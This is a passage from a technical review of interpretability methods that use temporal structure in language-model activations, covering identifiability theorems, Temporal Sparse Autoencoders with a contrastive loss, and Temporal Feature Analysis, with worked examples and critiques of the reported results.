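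More directions can be identified in higher dimensions. *Generic uniqueness of a structured matrix factorization* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2016) proves a general theorem about sums of this kind. For real-valued signals in m dimensions, the theorem implies that the directions are unique for up to m(m − 1)/2 signals, except in special cases with probability zero. With 768 dimensions, that is 294,528 signals, far more than the 16,384 features in SynthSAEBench.

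However, the theorem needs at least as many lags as signals, and the signals' autocorrelations must be linearly independent of one another. A sequence of 256 tokens has only 255 lags. For such cases there is an older condition due to Kruskal, which *Operational modal analysis of under-determined system based on Bayesian CP decomposition* (2023) uses to separate the vibrations of a structure with too few sensors. With R signals and L matrices, where neither m nor L exceeds R, it normally guarantees unique directions if

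2m + L ≥ 2R + 2

For 768 dimensions, 255 lags and the ordinary covariance, this gives up to 895 signals. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so more signals may be identifiable. Neither guarantee holds if any two signals have the same autocorrelation at every lag.

Finding the feature directions is also not enough to recover the activations. *Tensor Decompositions, State of the Art and Applications* (2009) explains that when there are more signals than sensors, the mixture can sometimes be identified, but extracting the signals requires further knowledge about them, such as their distribution. In an SAE, lagged covariances could at best determine the decoder. The encoder would still have to rely on something like sparsity to infer which features are active.

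### Several tokens with the same active features

Shared activity helps in a different way if the dictionary is already known. The task is then to find which dictionary directions are active, given several activation vectors that all use the same directions.

Suppose a dictionary has four directions in three dimensions. Three are the axes d₁, d₂ and d₃, and the fourth, d₄, points along (1, 1, −1). The activation vector (1, 1, 0) is the sum of d₁ and d₂, but it is also the sum of d₃ and 1.73 times d₄. Both explanations use two active features with positive magnitudes, so we can't use sparsity to choose between them.

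Now suppose the same features are active on the next token, with magnitudes of 2 and 1, so that its vector is (2, 1, 0). Any combination of d₃ and d₄ has equal first and second coordinates, so only d₁ and d₂ can explain both tokens.

If the magnitudes had stayed at 1 and 1, the second token would have given the same equation as the first, and both explanations would still have fit. Doubling both wouldn't have helped, because (2, 2, 0) is twice the first vector. A new equation requires a change in the proportions between the active features' magnitudes.

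The general bounds use the spark of the dictionary, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. It is 4 in the example. One activation vector is certain to determine its k active features if

k < spark / 2

With several vectors that share the same k active features, Davies and Eldar (2010), in *Rank Awareness in Joint Sparse Recovery*, show that the exact condition is

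k < (spark − 1 + r) / 2

where r is the number of linearly independent codes among them. In the example, one vector guarantees only k = 1, while two vectors with r = 2 guarantee k = 2. In ten dimensions, where the spark is at most 11, the limit is five active features for one vector, six for r = 3 and nine for r = 9. If r is 1, the second bound is the same as the first, however many tokens there are.

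With r = k, finding the active features is also easy, because the activation vectors span the same space as the active directions. It is enough to check which directions lie in that space. In the example, the two vectors span the plane in which the third coordinate is zero, and only d₁ and d₂ lie in it. But Davies and Eldar prove that several popular methods for joint recovery, which process the vectors together, do no better in the worst case when r is larger.

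Constant magnitudes still help against noise. If the true magnitudes are 1.2 and 1 on every token, the closest that d₃ and d₄ can get to (1.2, 1, 0) is a distance of 0.14. When the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.3, one token isn't enough to reliably tell the two pairs apart. Averaging 20 tokens reduces that standard deviation to 0.07, provided the noise is independent from token to token. If the magnitudes were exactly equal, the distance would be zero and averaging wouldn't help.

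These bounds are worst-case guarantees for noiseless data. Davies and Eldar note that for almost all dictionaries, a single vector determines almost all codes if there are more dimensions than active features. The vector (1, 1, 0) was an unlucky case, and (2, 1, 0) alone would have been enough.

For dictionaries the size of those in language models, the worst-case bound may not be the obstacle. If the directions in SynthSAEBench have the largest possible spark, 769, one vector is enough to identify up to 384 active features, and on average only 34 are active. Suppose 20 of those 34 persist and the other 14 are replaced at every token. Treating ten tokens as one problem would then raise the number of active features from 34 to 160, but the bound only from 384 to 388.

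The spark of a learned dictionary is also practically impossible to check, because computing it means searching through subsets of directions (*A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, 2026). These bounds take the dictionary as given, while an SAE has to learn it. They may explain why several tokens could help an encoder, but they don't show that joint training finds better directions.

### Slow features

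Slow feature analysis finds outputs that change as little as possible from one moment to the next, which Wiskott (2003) defines as minimising the average squared rate of change. Each output must have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, which excludes constants, and must be uncorrelated with the outputs ranked before it.

For tokens, the rate of change is the difference between neighbours. An output u with variance 1 and a lag-one autocorrelation of ρ has an average squared difference of

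E[(u_{t+1} − u_t)²] = 2 − 2ρ

The two signals from the first example score 0.2 and 1.6. If the outputs must be linear functions of the input, no mixture of the two can score below 0.2, so the first output is the slow signal and the second is the fast one. Blaschke, Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *What Is the Relation Between Slow Feature Analysis and Independent Component Analysis?*, prove that this linear version is equivalent to separation by a single lagged covariance, as in AMUSE. It therefore has the same weakness. *Estimating Driving Forces of Nonstationary Time Series with Slow Feature Analysis* says that slow feature analysis may recover only a linear mixture of the signals when they don't have clearly different timescales.

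Allowing nonlinear outputs creates a new problem, because a function of a slow signal can also be slow. If the first signal is a Gaussian process with an autocorrelation of 0.9, its square has an autocorrelation of 0.81. A suitable cubic function has 0.73, and so on down to 0.21 for a polynomial of degree 15. All of these are slower than the second signal, so it would be the sixteenth output.

*What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?* (2024) explains that, in theory, if different sources always produce different inputs, the best outputs of slow feature analysis depend only on the sources and not on how they were mixed. When the sources are independent, each output is a product of functions of the individual sources, so it may not be a source itself. *An Extension of Slow Feature Analysis for Nonlinear Blind Source Separation* (Sprekeler, Zito and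 Wiskott, 2014) deals with this by reconstructing the sources one after another. In simulations, its algorithm reliably separated a complicated nonlinear mixture of two audio signals.

### Nonlinear mixtures with temporal structure

Without temporal structure, the original signals cannot be recovered from a nonlinear mixture unless the mixing is restricted. For example, we can plot two independent standard normal signals as points in the plane and rotate each point around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. This mixes the signals but leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so independent draws cannot reveal the mixing. Three methods use the order of the samples to solve this problem, and each has its own proof.

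*Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) uses changes in the signals' distributions over time to identify them. The method cuts a series into segments and trains a neural network to tell which segment each point came from. To do this well, the network has to represent whatever differs between segments. The method requires that the signals be independent of each other, that the mixing be smooth and invertible, and that a parameter of each signal, such as one controlling its variance, change between segments. With unlimited data and a perfect classifier, the network's last layer is then a linear mixture of a fixed function of each signal, such as its square, and ordinary ICA can undo that mixture.

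The changes also have to differ enough between signals. Suppose the first signal's parameter is 0.6 higher in the second segment than in the first, and 0.3 higher in the third. A second signal with corresponding changes of 0.1 and 0.4 meets the condition, but one with changes of 0.2 and 0.1 does not, because both are a third of the first signal's changes.

*Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources* (Hyvarinen and Morioka, 2017) presents permutation-contrastive learning, which works even if the signals' distributions never change. A network learns to distinguish pairs of neighbouring points from pairs whose second point comes from a random time. The signals must be independent, and each signal's dependence on its own past must differ in a certain way from that of a Gaussian process. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) notes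 that the method can then separate signals with identical distributions. For Gaussian signals, it undoes only the nonlinear part of the mixing.

SlowVAE uses the fact that many things stay the same for a while and then jump. Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, measured how objects move and change size in over 300,000 transitions from natural videos. Most changes were tiny and a few were large. Their model gives a change of size Δ in one factor a probability density proportional to

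exp(−λ|Δ|^α)

with α < 2, where α = 2 would be a Gaussian. A value of about 0.5 fitted the videos best, but they used 1 because it made the method simpler.

An example shows why α has to be below 2. If one factor jumps by 1 and the other doesn't change, the change is (1, 0). In a representation rotated like the first example, the same jump might appear as (0.8, 0.6). With α = 1, the sum in the exponent is 1 for the true factors and 1.4 for the rotated ones, so the true factors are more probable. With α = 2, both sums are 1, so the two representations are equally probable.

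Klindt and colleagues prove that the factors are then identifiable up to order and sign. The proof requires independent factors with a normal distribution at each moment, a generator that never maps two different sets of factors to the same image, and a learned model with the correct α and λ. They acknowledge that real data violate several of these conditions and that real factors may depend on each other.

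### Do features in language models meet the conditions?

The table shows which proofs allow four properties that features in language models probably have.

| Result | More features than dimensions | Correlated within a token | Same autocorrelations | Influence on later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMUSE, SOBI, linear slow feature analysis | no | no | no | no |
| Decomposing many lagged covariances | up to a limit | no | no | no |
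| Shared active features, known dictionary | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Time-contrastive learning | no | only through segments | yes | no |
| Permutation-contrastive learning | no | no | yes | no |
| SlowVAE | no | no | yes | no |

The first column excludes most of the results. Under the linear representation hypothesis, the mixing is linear, so a proof doesn't need to cover nonlinear mixtures. But the last three proofs also require the mixing to be invertible, which superposition rules out. Requiring sparse codes can restore uniqueness, but none of the three proofs includes that requirement.

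Correlations between features within a token may reduce accuracy less. The two features that shared a topic in the earlier example have a correlation of 0.25. AMUSE and SOBI produce uncorrelated outputs, so they can't match both features exactly, but their outputs could still have an average correlation of up to 0.99 with the true features. With 100 such features on one topic, that maximum falls to 0.91.

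Time-contrastive learning can tolerate this kind of correlation if each segment stays on or off the topic, because the features are then independent within a segment. But its proof excludes two features that respond only to that topic, and equally strongly, because they rise and fall together across segments. The proof could cover them only if they responded differently to some other topic.

Similar timescales are a serious problem for methods based on autocorrelation. If a model had only 768 features, with lag-one autocorrelations spread evenly between 0 and 1, neighbouring values would differ by 0.0013. Even if every token counted as an independent observation, it would take about 210 million tokens to reduce the tilt between two features with neighbouring values to 3 degrees. Using more lags would help only if the features differed more at those lags. Permutation-contrastive learning and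 SlowVAE avoid the problem because they rely on how the changes are distributed. SlowVAE assumes that features change rarely and abruptly, and that their values are normally distributed. A feature that usually stays on or off for many tokens fits the first assumption but not the second.

Influence between features causes an error that more data can't remove. In the first example, suppose the first signal also influences the second, with a correlation of 0.2 one token later, but the second doesn't influence the first. Algorithms of this type commonly average the two correlations, which gives 0.1. By the formula for the tilt, the recovered directions are then 8 degrees off.

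AMUSE and SOBI assume that autocorrelations stay constant along a text, but *Priors in Time* found that similarity at a given lag varies with position. The methods still work if features are uncorrelated with each other at every position, because averaging the lagged covariances over positions still gives a sum with one term per feature. Time-contrastive learning depends on statistics that change along the text.

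A theorem by Song and colleagues, whose planted dynamics appeared in the previous section, comes closest to matching language models. It lets features influence each other and identifies them up to order and scale, but it requires the links between them to be sparse. No feature may have a neighbour that is linked to all of that feature's other neighbours, so a tightly connected group of features on one topic could violate the condition. The theorem also assumes an invertible mixing and a smooth probability density that is positive everywhere. A feature that is exactly zero on most tokens has no such density, so the theorem doesn't cover the sparse features that SAEs look for.

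*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* cites time-contrastive learning and SlowVAE as forerunners of its reward for similar codes on neighbouring tokens. The connection is an analogy, and the proofs for those earlier methods do not apply to this reward. The reward uses the cosine between codes, which stays the same if all codes are rotated together, so it can't identify individual features by itself. Sparsity and reconstruction have to do that.

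## What happens when neighbouring tokens are pushed towards the same code?

The Temporal SAE is a token-by-token SAE with an extra training loss that pushes some of its latents towards similar values on neighbouring tokens. In tests on two language models, those latents became smoother and more informative about the subject of a text, with little drop in reconstruction quality. But these tests had no planted features to compare the latents with. A later study found that the latents trained to be steady did not clearly follow longer-lasting signals than the others.

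### Steady and changing variables

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* starts from a simple model of a speaker in which two kinds of variables determine the next word. High-level variables (h_t), such as the topic and the speaker's intent, persist from word to word. Low-level variables (l_t), such as grammatical gender, apply to only one word. In a sentence about photosynthesis, "plant biology" would be high-level and "plural noun" low-level.

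Two assumptions connect these variables to activation vectors. The first is that any two tokens in a sequence have nearly the same high-level variables. The second is that the high-level variables alone reconstruct the activation vector to within an error ε, and the low-level variables account for the rest.

Taken literally, the two assumptions limit how far apart neighbouring activation vectors can be. If the same h reconstructs two vectors to within ε, they are at most 2ε apart. *Tokenized SAEs* found that activation vectors often resemble the vector for the latest token alone. Neighbouring vectors can therefore be far apart, so either ε is large or the high-level variables change from token to token.

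### The loss

The encoder and decoder are those of a BatchTopK SAE with about 16,000 latents and k = 20. The first 20 percent of the latents form the high-level group and the other 80 percent the low-level group. The reconstruction loss on one activation vector is

L_rec = ‖a_t − â_high‖² + ‖a_t − â‖²

where â_high uses only the high-level latents and â uses all of them. If a_t is (3, 4), the high-level latents give (3, 0) and all the latents together give (3, 3.5), the loss is 16 + 0.25. The Matryoshka SAE in the experiments has the same nested loss and the same 20/80 split, so it is a good control for the term that comes next.

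Training loads activation vectors in pairs of neighbours and shuffles the pairs, so that a batch contains N pairs from many texts. Let z_i be the high-level code of the current token in pair i, z′_i the high-level code of the token before it, and s_ij the cosine similarity between z_i and z′_j. The contrastive loss is

L_contr = −(1/N) Σ_i log[exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij)] − (1/N) Σ_j log[exp(s_jj) / Σ_i exp(s_ij)]

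The first sum is low when each current token is more similar to its own predecessor than to the predecessors in other pairs. The second sum compares each predecessor with the current tokens in the same way, which makes the loss symmetric. The full loss is the sum of L_rec over the batch plus αL_contr, with α = 1 in the experiments. The contrastive term does not include the low-level latents.

### A batch of two pairs

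Suppose a batch has one pair from an article on chess and one from a recipe, and there are only two high-level latents.

| Pair | Code of the current token | Code of the token before |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Recipe | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The similarities are s₁₁ = 0.8, s₁₂ = 0, s₂₁ = 0.6 and s₂₂ = 1. The terms of the first sum are

−log[e^0.8 / (e^0.8 + e^0)] = 0.37 and −log[e^1 / (e^0.6 + e^1)] = 0.51

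with an average of 0.44. In the second sum they are 0.60 and 0.31, with an average of 0.46, so the loss is 0.90. The largest term, 0.60, comes from the earlier chess token, whose code is almost as similar to the recipe token as to its own neighbour.

If that code were (1, 0), each token would match its neighbour exactly and have nothing in common with the other pair. The loss would then be 0.63, the lowest possible value for two pairs, because latents cannot be negative and so their cosine similarity is never below 0.

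If every token has the same code, all four similarities are 1 and the loss rises to 2 log 2, or about 1.39. A penalty that only compared neighbours, such as ‖z_i − z′_i‖², would be zero for this constant code, its lowest possible value. The loss therefore includes the other pairs in the batch to keep the codes from becoming constant, which the study calls "smoothness collapse". *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the same loss to video, gives the same reason for including them.

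The reconstruction loss also discourages a constant code, since constant high-level latents could only produce one vector. When the researchers replaced the contrastive loss with the squared difference, the high-level codes did not collapse and even became less smooth. But they also became less informative. Accuracy fell by 0.07 in identifying the subject of a text and by 0.10 in identifying which text a token came from. So the comparison with other pairs seems to help even when reconstruction prevents a collapse.

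It also means that the loss favours features that stay active throughout a passage and are absent from most other passages. A latent for "this text is in English" is steady, but it would gain almost nothing because it would make nearly all pairs similar. A latent for a name that recurs every fifty tokens would gain nothing, because it is off on the neighbouring token. The same goes for the conceptual latents that Der and colleagues describe as firing at scattered positions.

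### Results on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B

The researchers trained all three designs on text from the Pile, using layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Model | SAE | Variance explained | Latents that ever fire | Smoothness, all latents | High-level | Low-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Temporal | 0.94 | 87% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pythia | Matryoshka | 0.95 | 89% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
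| Pythia | BatchTopK | 0.95 | 84% | 0.13 | – | – |
| Gemma | Temporal | 0.75 | 78% | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Gemma | Matryoshka | 0.75 | 76% | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Gemma | BatchTopK | 0.76 | 66% | 0.13 | – | – |

Reconstruction is nearly as good with the contrastive loss as without it. Over the whole dictionary, the Temporal SAE is hardly smoother than the others, but its high-level latents become smoother and its low-level latents rougher. Lower smoothness scores mean smoother latents.

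For each latent that fires in a sequence, the smoothness score takes its largest change in value between neighbouring tokens, divided by how far the activation vector moved at that step. It then averages over latents and sequences. Suppose the activation vector moves by 10 at every step. A latent with values 0, 4, 4, 4, 0 scores 0.4, and so does one with values 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, although the second keeps switching on and off. The score measures the steepest step, so it is a poor measure of how long a latent stays active.

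*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* has better evidence in an appendix, a score that depends on how much of a latent's variance survives averaging over eight tokens. Judging by its values, the score is the original variance divided by the variance after averaging, which would be about 8 for independent values and close to 1 for a slowly changing signal. The high-level group scored 3.17 and the low-level group 8.21, compared with 5.87 and 4.99 for the two groups of the Matryoshka SAE. By this measure, the contrastive loss did separate slow latents from fast ones.

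### What the probes detect

The researchers also trained probes on the codes for 20 tokens from each of many questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The probes used 1, 5, 10, 20 or all latents to identify the subject, the question a token came from, or the token's part of speech. The Temporal SAE did clearly better than both other SAEs on subject and question, and about as well on part of speech. The researchers found the same pattern on two other datasets, from Wikipedia and the web.

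The result for questions is less surprising, because the contrastive loss trains the codes to match a token with its neighbour and not with tokens from other texts, which is close to telling which question a token belongs to. Subject is a more independent test, because training never uses subject labels and the loss even pushes apart the codes of two biology texts in the same batch. Still, a subject probe could benefit from recognising individual questions if tokens from one question were in both its training and test data. Holding out whole documents, as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* did for its own subject probes, rules this out.

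Probes on each group recovered more information about subject and question from the high-level latents, while information about part of speech was spread equally between the groups. The researchers attribute this equal spread to the nested loss. That makes sense, because the high-level latents have to reconstruct the whole activation vector by themselves, and they can't do that well if they ignore what is specific to the current word.

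### Comparing with more distant tokens

In another version, the researchers paired each token with a randomly chosen token up to 24 tokens earlier. On Pythia, with probes that used five latents, accuracy rose by 0.11 for the question but fell by 0.10 for part of speech and by 0.02 for subject.

The distance between the compared tokens matters. If the earlier example feature, with runs of 20 tokens on average, is active now, there is a 95 percent chance that it was also active on the previous token. For a feature that lasts 1,000 tokens, the chance is 99.9 percent, so comparing neighbours hardly distinguishes the two. With a random token from the previous 24, the chances are 56 and 99 percent, so the loss favours features that last for a whole question over those that last for a phrase or a sentence.

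Making the high-level group larger had a similar effect. When it contained half of all latents, accuracy rose by 0.09 for the question and by 0.02 for subject, but fell by 0.08 for part of speech. Neither change affected the smoothness score of the high-level group. Shrinking the group to 10 percent of latents raised its smoothness by 0.02 but changed accuracy by no more than 0.01 on any of the three tasks. The differences have no error bars, but they suggest that smoothness poorly predicts even what the probes can find.

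### Smoother codes and truer features

The contrastive loss directly rewards smooth codes, so finding them after training is no evidence that the language model's features are smooth. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* likewise describes the high-level latents as smooth by design.

The best reply is that the Temporal SAE compares neighbours only in its training loss, and its encoder still computes each code from a single activation vector. A latent can therefore stay active over a passage only if something in each of the passage's vectors activates it. There is also good reason to think lasting signals exist, since projections along the latents of ordinary SAEs stay raised for hundreds of tokens in natural documents.

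But a latent can also become steady by blending features that alternate. Suppose a passage on one topic alternates between two features, A and B, which are at right angles and have magnitude 0.5, and a passage on another topic alternates between C and D. A batch contains one pair from each passage. The table compares two dictionaries. The first has one high-level latent for each feature. The second has one high-level latent halfway between A and B, another halfway between C and D, and low-level latents for the differences.

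| | One latent per feature | Blended latents |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between neighbours' high-level codes | 0 | 1 |
| Reconstruction loss, both pairs | 0 | 0.25 |
| Contrastive loss | 1.39 | 0.63 |
| Total loss | 1.39 | 0.88 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.71 |

The blended dictionary would have the lower training loss even though it recovers the features less well. If the features had a magnitude of 1, the blended dictionary's reconstruction loss would be 1 and its total loss 1.63, which is higher than the correct dictionary's total. Which dictionary a real Temporal SAE learns would depend on the magnitude of the features and the weight of the contrastive loss.

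Probing could lead to the same mistake. If a probe had to detect the first topic with a single latent, the blended latent would be right on every token, while a latent for A would miss half of them. Subject probes can therefore improve while recovery gets worse. Anyone who only wants to know the topic may prefer the blended latent. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it justifies the latent only as a topic detector, not as a feature of the model.

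In a language model, the activation vectors may also contain a separate direction for the topic, which the contrastive loss could find without blending anything. An experimenter can tell which of these happens only by planting features. They could plant steady features together with brief ones that share a topic, then score a Temporal SAE and a Matryoshka SAE with the same split against both kinds. TempBench, the panel from *Crosscoding Through Time*, has synthetic tasks that could be used similarly.

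The study comes closest to testing feature quality with a benchmark for absorption, which occurs when a latent for a general concept fails to fire because a more specific latent has taken over part of its role. The Temporal SAE had a mean absorption fraction of 0.24 and split a feature over 2.19 latents on average, compared with 0.22 and 1.96 for the Matryoshka SAE. These differences are small compared with the spread, so the contrastive loss did not clearly help or hurt.

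### Two groups that persistence does not clearly separate

If the high-level latents represent lasting features, the signal along their directions should last longer. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* trained its own Temporal SAEs on the same layers of Pythia and Gemma and measured this with R, the share of a signal's initial rise that remains after a given number of tokens. R did not clearly separate the high-level group from the low-level group. It did separate groups of latents that the study had sorted by timescale in a design of its own, so it can detect such differences.

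One explanation is that the groups have a fixed size. The high-level group has about 3,277 places, however many lasting features there are. If training finds only 1,000, other latents fill the remaining 2,277 places and pull the group's median towards that of the low-level group. If there are 5,000, many end up in the low-level group. The timescales learned in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* also form a continuous range with no obvious dividing point.

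Another explanation is that the contrastive loss acts on the codes, which the SAE's encoder produces, while R is computed from the activation vector's projections onto the decoder's directions. The encoder's response can stay steady through a passage even if the projection onto the matching decoder direction fades as quickly as the projections onto other directions.

In the Temporal SAE's defence, R can stay high for a latent that represents a single word, because the word's direction may overlap with that of a lasting topic. This would raise the low-level group's scores and hide a real difference between the groups. Training also compares only neighbouring tokens, whereas R covers up to 512 tokens, so the loss does not directly train the groups to differ at long lags.

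The retrained SAEs may also differ from the originals. On Gemma, the smoothness scores were 0.10 for the high-level group and 0.15 for the low-level group, matching the original study. On Pythia they were 0.18 and 0.11, compared with 0.09 and 0.17 in the original, so the high-level group was now the rougher one. If the groups fail to separate on Pythia, the reason could therefore be that the retraining did not reproduce the original training. The formula in the original paper gives equal weight to the reconstruction by all latents and the reconstruction by the high-level latents. The retrained version gave the first four times as much weight as the second, as did Wang and colleagues when they trained a Temporal SAE as a baseline for their chunk-level SAE.

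The same study did find some subject information in the high-level group. It joined four sentences on different subjects, subtracted the mean code, and compared the codes of all tokens. For the high-level group, average similarity was 0.14 higher within a sentence than between sentences. BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs showed almost no difference. For the slowest latents of the study's own design, the gap was 0.57 when each latent carried its value forward from earlier tokens and 0.03 when it did not. So on this one text, the Temporal SAE did well for a method that reads one token at a time, although its groups do not differ clearly in persistence.

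The Temporal SAE paper notes that it tested only one division into two groups. It suggests adding levels for sentences, paragraphs and books, which would suit a range of timescales better but need more memory. The existing version already loads a second activation vector for every token it trains on.

### Joined texts, preference data and steering

One example in the study is a text that joins Newton's *Principia* in Latin, a genetics question and the Bhagavad Gita in English. The Temporal SAE's most active latents changed at the boundaries between the three parts. The Matryoshka SAE's most active latents, one of which responded to the word "the", fired across all three parts and fluctuated from token to token.

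In the test with Darwin's letter and *Animal Farm*, some latents that were active on one passage also fired on unrelated later passages, perhaps because the language model had retained earlier context. The contrastive loss may also have produced latents broad enough to respond to the later passage itself. Running the language model on the later passage alone would help distinguish these explanations, because a latent that still fires can't be responding to retained context.

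The researchers also applied the Temporal SAE to an Anthropic dataset of paired chatbot answers, in which people had marked the less harmful answer in each pair. The latents that were more active in rejected answers included some for crime and violence, but also some for formal language and transition words. These latents led the researchers to notice a length bias in the data, with rejected answers averaging 49 tokens and preferred ones 38. The corresponding latents of the Matryoshka SAE, such as one for bicycle components, had little to do with safety. The result is useful whether or not the latents match the model's features.

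Steering gives more direct evidence about the directions, because it changes what the model does. The researchers increased one latent at a time in Gemma-2-2B, for 30 latents, and had another language model grade whether the output contained the concept and whether it was coherent. The Temporal SAE had a better trade-off between concept presence and coherence than both Matryoshka SAEs, which tended to make the model repeat tokens at high strengths. However, the grader used a separate set of latent descriptions for each SAE, and those for one Matryoshka SAE were more specific and so harder to satisfy.

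The researchers attribute the success to high-level latents. But at least seven of the steered latents they list, including those for vaccines and for smells, are numbered well beyond the first 20 percent of the dictionary. If the numbering follows the paper's definition, these seven belong to the low-level group, which the contrastive loss did not train to stay steady from one token to the next.

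## What happens when a dictionary carries information forward?

The Temporal SAE's encoder reads one activation vector at a time. Two other designs use earlier tokens in the reconstruction. Both produce codes that follow the subject or events of a text better than ordinary SAE codes do, but neither clearly improves reconstruction. Some of the smoothness of these codes comes from averaging over earlier tokens, which would make almost any code smoother.

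### Predicting first and coding the remainder

*Priors in Time* proposes Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA). As published at ICLR 2026, *Priors in Time* calls the design a Temporal SAE, but it is unrelated to the contrastive design of that name. TFA splits each activation vector into a part that the context makes predictable and a part that is new:

a_t = D z_p,t + D z_n,t

D is the dictionary, z_p,t is the predicted code and z_n,t is the novel code. To compute the predicted code, TFA first encodes all the activation vectors without any limit on active latents. An attention layer then compares the encoding of the current token with those of earlier tokens and takes a weighted average of the earlier ones. The novel code is an ordinary sparse code for whatever is left:

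z_n,t = σ(Dᵀ(a_t − D z_p,t))

where σ is a TopK or BatchTopK step. Training minimises the average of

‖a_t − D(z_p,t + z_n,t)‖²

and the limit on active latents applies only to the novel code.

Suppose D consists of three directions at right angles, the two earlier vectors were (4, 0, 0) and (4, 2, 0), and the current one is (4, 0, 3). If attention weights the earlier vectors equally, the predicted part is (4, 1, 0). The remainder is (0, −1, 3), and with k = 1 the novel code keeps only the 3. The reconstruction is (4, 1, 3). The first feature costs nothing from the sparse budget because it was already active, and the third takes up the one available place because it is new. The second feature has ended, but a trace of it remains. (The implementation also rescales the predicted part to fit the current vector as closely as possible, which this example leaves out.)

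An ordinary SAE treats the codes themselves as independent over time, whereas TFA makes this assumption only about the remainder:

P(z_1, …, z_T) = P_n(z_1 − z_p,1) × … × P_n(z_T − z_p,T)

The total codes can therefore depend on one another through the predicted part. The researchers acknowledge that the remainders need not be independent either. If attention captures only four fifths of a lasting feature, the other fifth stays in the remainder on every token.

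The attention layer uses the current vector to decide which earlier vectors to look at, so the "predicted" code is not strictly a prediction. Suppose a generator draws vectors independently and a feature fires on 1 percent of them. Among 500 earlier vectors, about five will contain the feature. If the current vector contains it too, attention can pick out those five and put the feature in the predicted code, even though the earlier vectors contain no information about whether it would be active now. An accurate predicted code therefore does not prove that tokens depend on each other.

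### What the predicted part contributes

The researchers trained TFA and three ordinary SAEs on a billion activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B. The table gives the normalised squared error, then the share of variance explained.

| Design | Stories | Web text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.20 / 0.60 | 0.19 / 0.69 | 0.20 / 0.65 |
| TopK SAE | 0.155 / 0.71 | 0.144 / 0.78 | 0.154 / 0.75 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.152 / 0.72 | 0.139 / 0.79 | 0.149 / 0.75 |
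| TFA without a novel code | 0.34 / 0.29 | 0.36 / 0.40 | 0.38 / 0.33 |
| TFA | 0.139 / 0.73 | 0.139 / 0.79 | 0.152 / 0.75 |

TFA does slightly better than the BatchTopK SAE on stories and matches it elsewhere. This is a modest result, given that TFA can add an unrestricted predicted code to its sparse one.

In the full design, the predicted part accounted for 74 to 81 percent of the reconstruction's length but explained only 11 to 17 percent of the variance by itself. The novel part explained 64 to 66 percent. *Priors in Time* compares the predicted part's share of length with its earlier finding that 500 preceding vectors capture up to 80 percent of the current one, but that figure was a share of variance. A mean vector shared by all tokens could produce the same pattern, because reconstructing it adds a lot of length and greatly reduces squared error but explains no variance. *Priors in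 Time* instead attributes the pattern to slow contextual information, and the predicted part probably contains both such information and the mean.

The loss depends only on the sum of the two codes, so it doesn't determine how a vector is divided between them. In the three-feature example, a novel code with k = 2 could reconstruct (4, 0, 3) exactly with no predicted part. During training, the novel part dominated at first, and the predicted part dominated after an unstable phase. In some runs the novel part then became dominant again, which made the predicted part useless. This was rare for Gemma but frequent for Llama until the researchers switched the novel code from TopK to BatchTopK. In a deeper layer of Llama, the predicted part never dominated. What TFA treats as predictable therefore depends partly on the training run and the layer. The researchers suggest scoring the predicted part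 on the activation vector and the novel part only on the remainder, but they did not test this.

The predicted code is also dense. In the Gemma version that the researchers examined, about 2,000 latents contributed to it, but its effective rank was only 20 to 30, compared with about 400 for the novel code, so its entries mostly rise and fall together. A person could not read this code one latent at a time, as they could an SAE's, but could study how it changes over a text. The usual tools for labelling latents still work on the novel code, and the researchers show examples for optimism, manipulation, universities and slang.

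### Slow signals, events and garden paths

To test whether the two codes separate slow from fast information, the researchers split the activations from short stories by frequency. The slow part contained changes that take at least 20 tokens to complete a cycle and made up about half of the signal. The researchers then compared the similarities between tokens in each part with those in each code, using CKA, a score that is 1 when the two patterns match.

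| | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | BatchTopK SAE | TFA, novel | TFA, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow part | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Fast part | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.18 |

The separation is clear, but an average over earlier tokens will always emphasise slow changes. A running average of the activation vectors, with nothing learned, would be a useful control.

The same control would help with the test on event boundaries. The researchers had GPT-5 write 50 short stories with abrupt changes. In one, two girls look at the stars and then open a laptop to write Python. The predicted code was much more similar between tokens from the same event than between tokens from different events. SAE codes showed little similarity in either case, and clustering them mostly grouped repetitions of the same word, such as every "and" in a story.

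Averaging alone can produce such a gap. If the activation vectors were pure noise, a running average of the last ten would have an average similarity of about 0.27 between tokens in the same 30-token event and 0.02 between tokens in adjacent events. TFA probably does more than average recent vectors, because its attention weights formed blocks that matched parts of events, whereas the weights in a running average don't depend on events. The version without a novel code also formed event blocks, but they were less clear.

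Garden-path sentences at first lead readers to the wrong grammar. In "The old man the boat", for example, "man" is a verb. The researchers compared 50 such sentences with clearer versions, such as "The sailors man the boat", by averaging the codes over the subject, the verb and the object. Similarities between these averages varied greatly for SAE codes but hardly changed for the predicted code. Clustering the tokens by the predicted code linked "man" with "the boat", while clustering by SAE codes matched the misleading reading.

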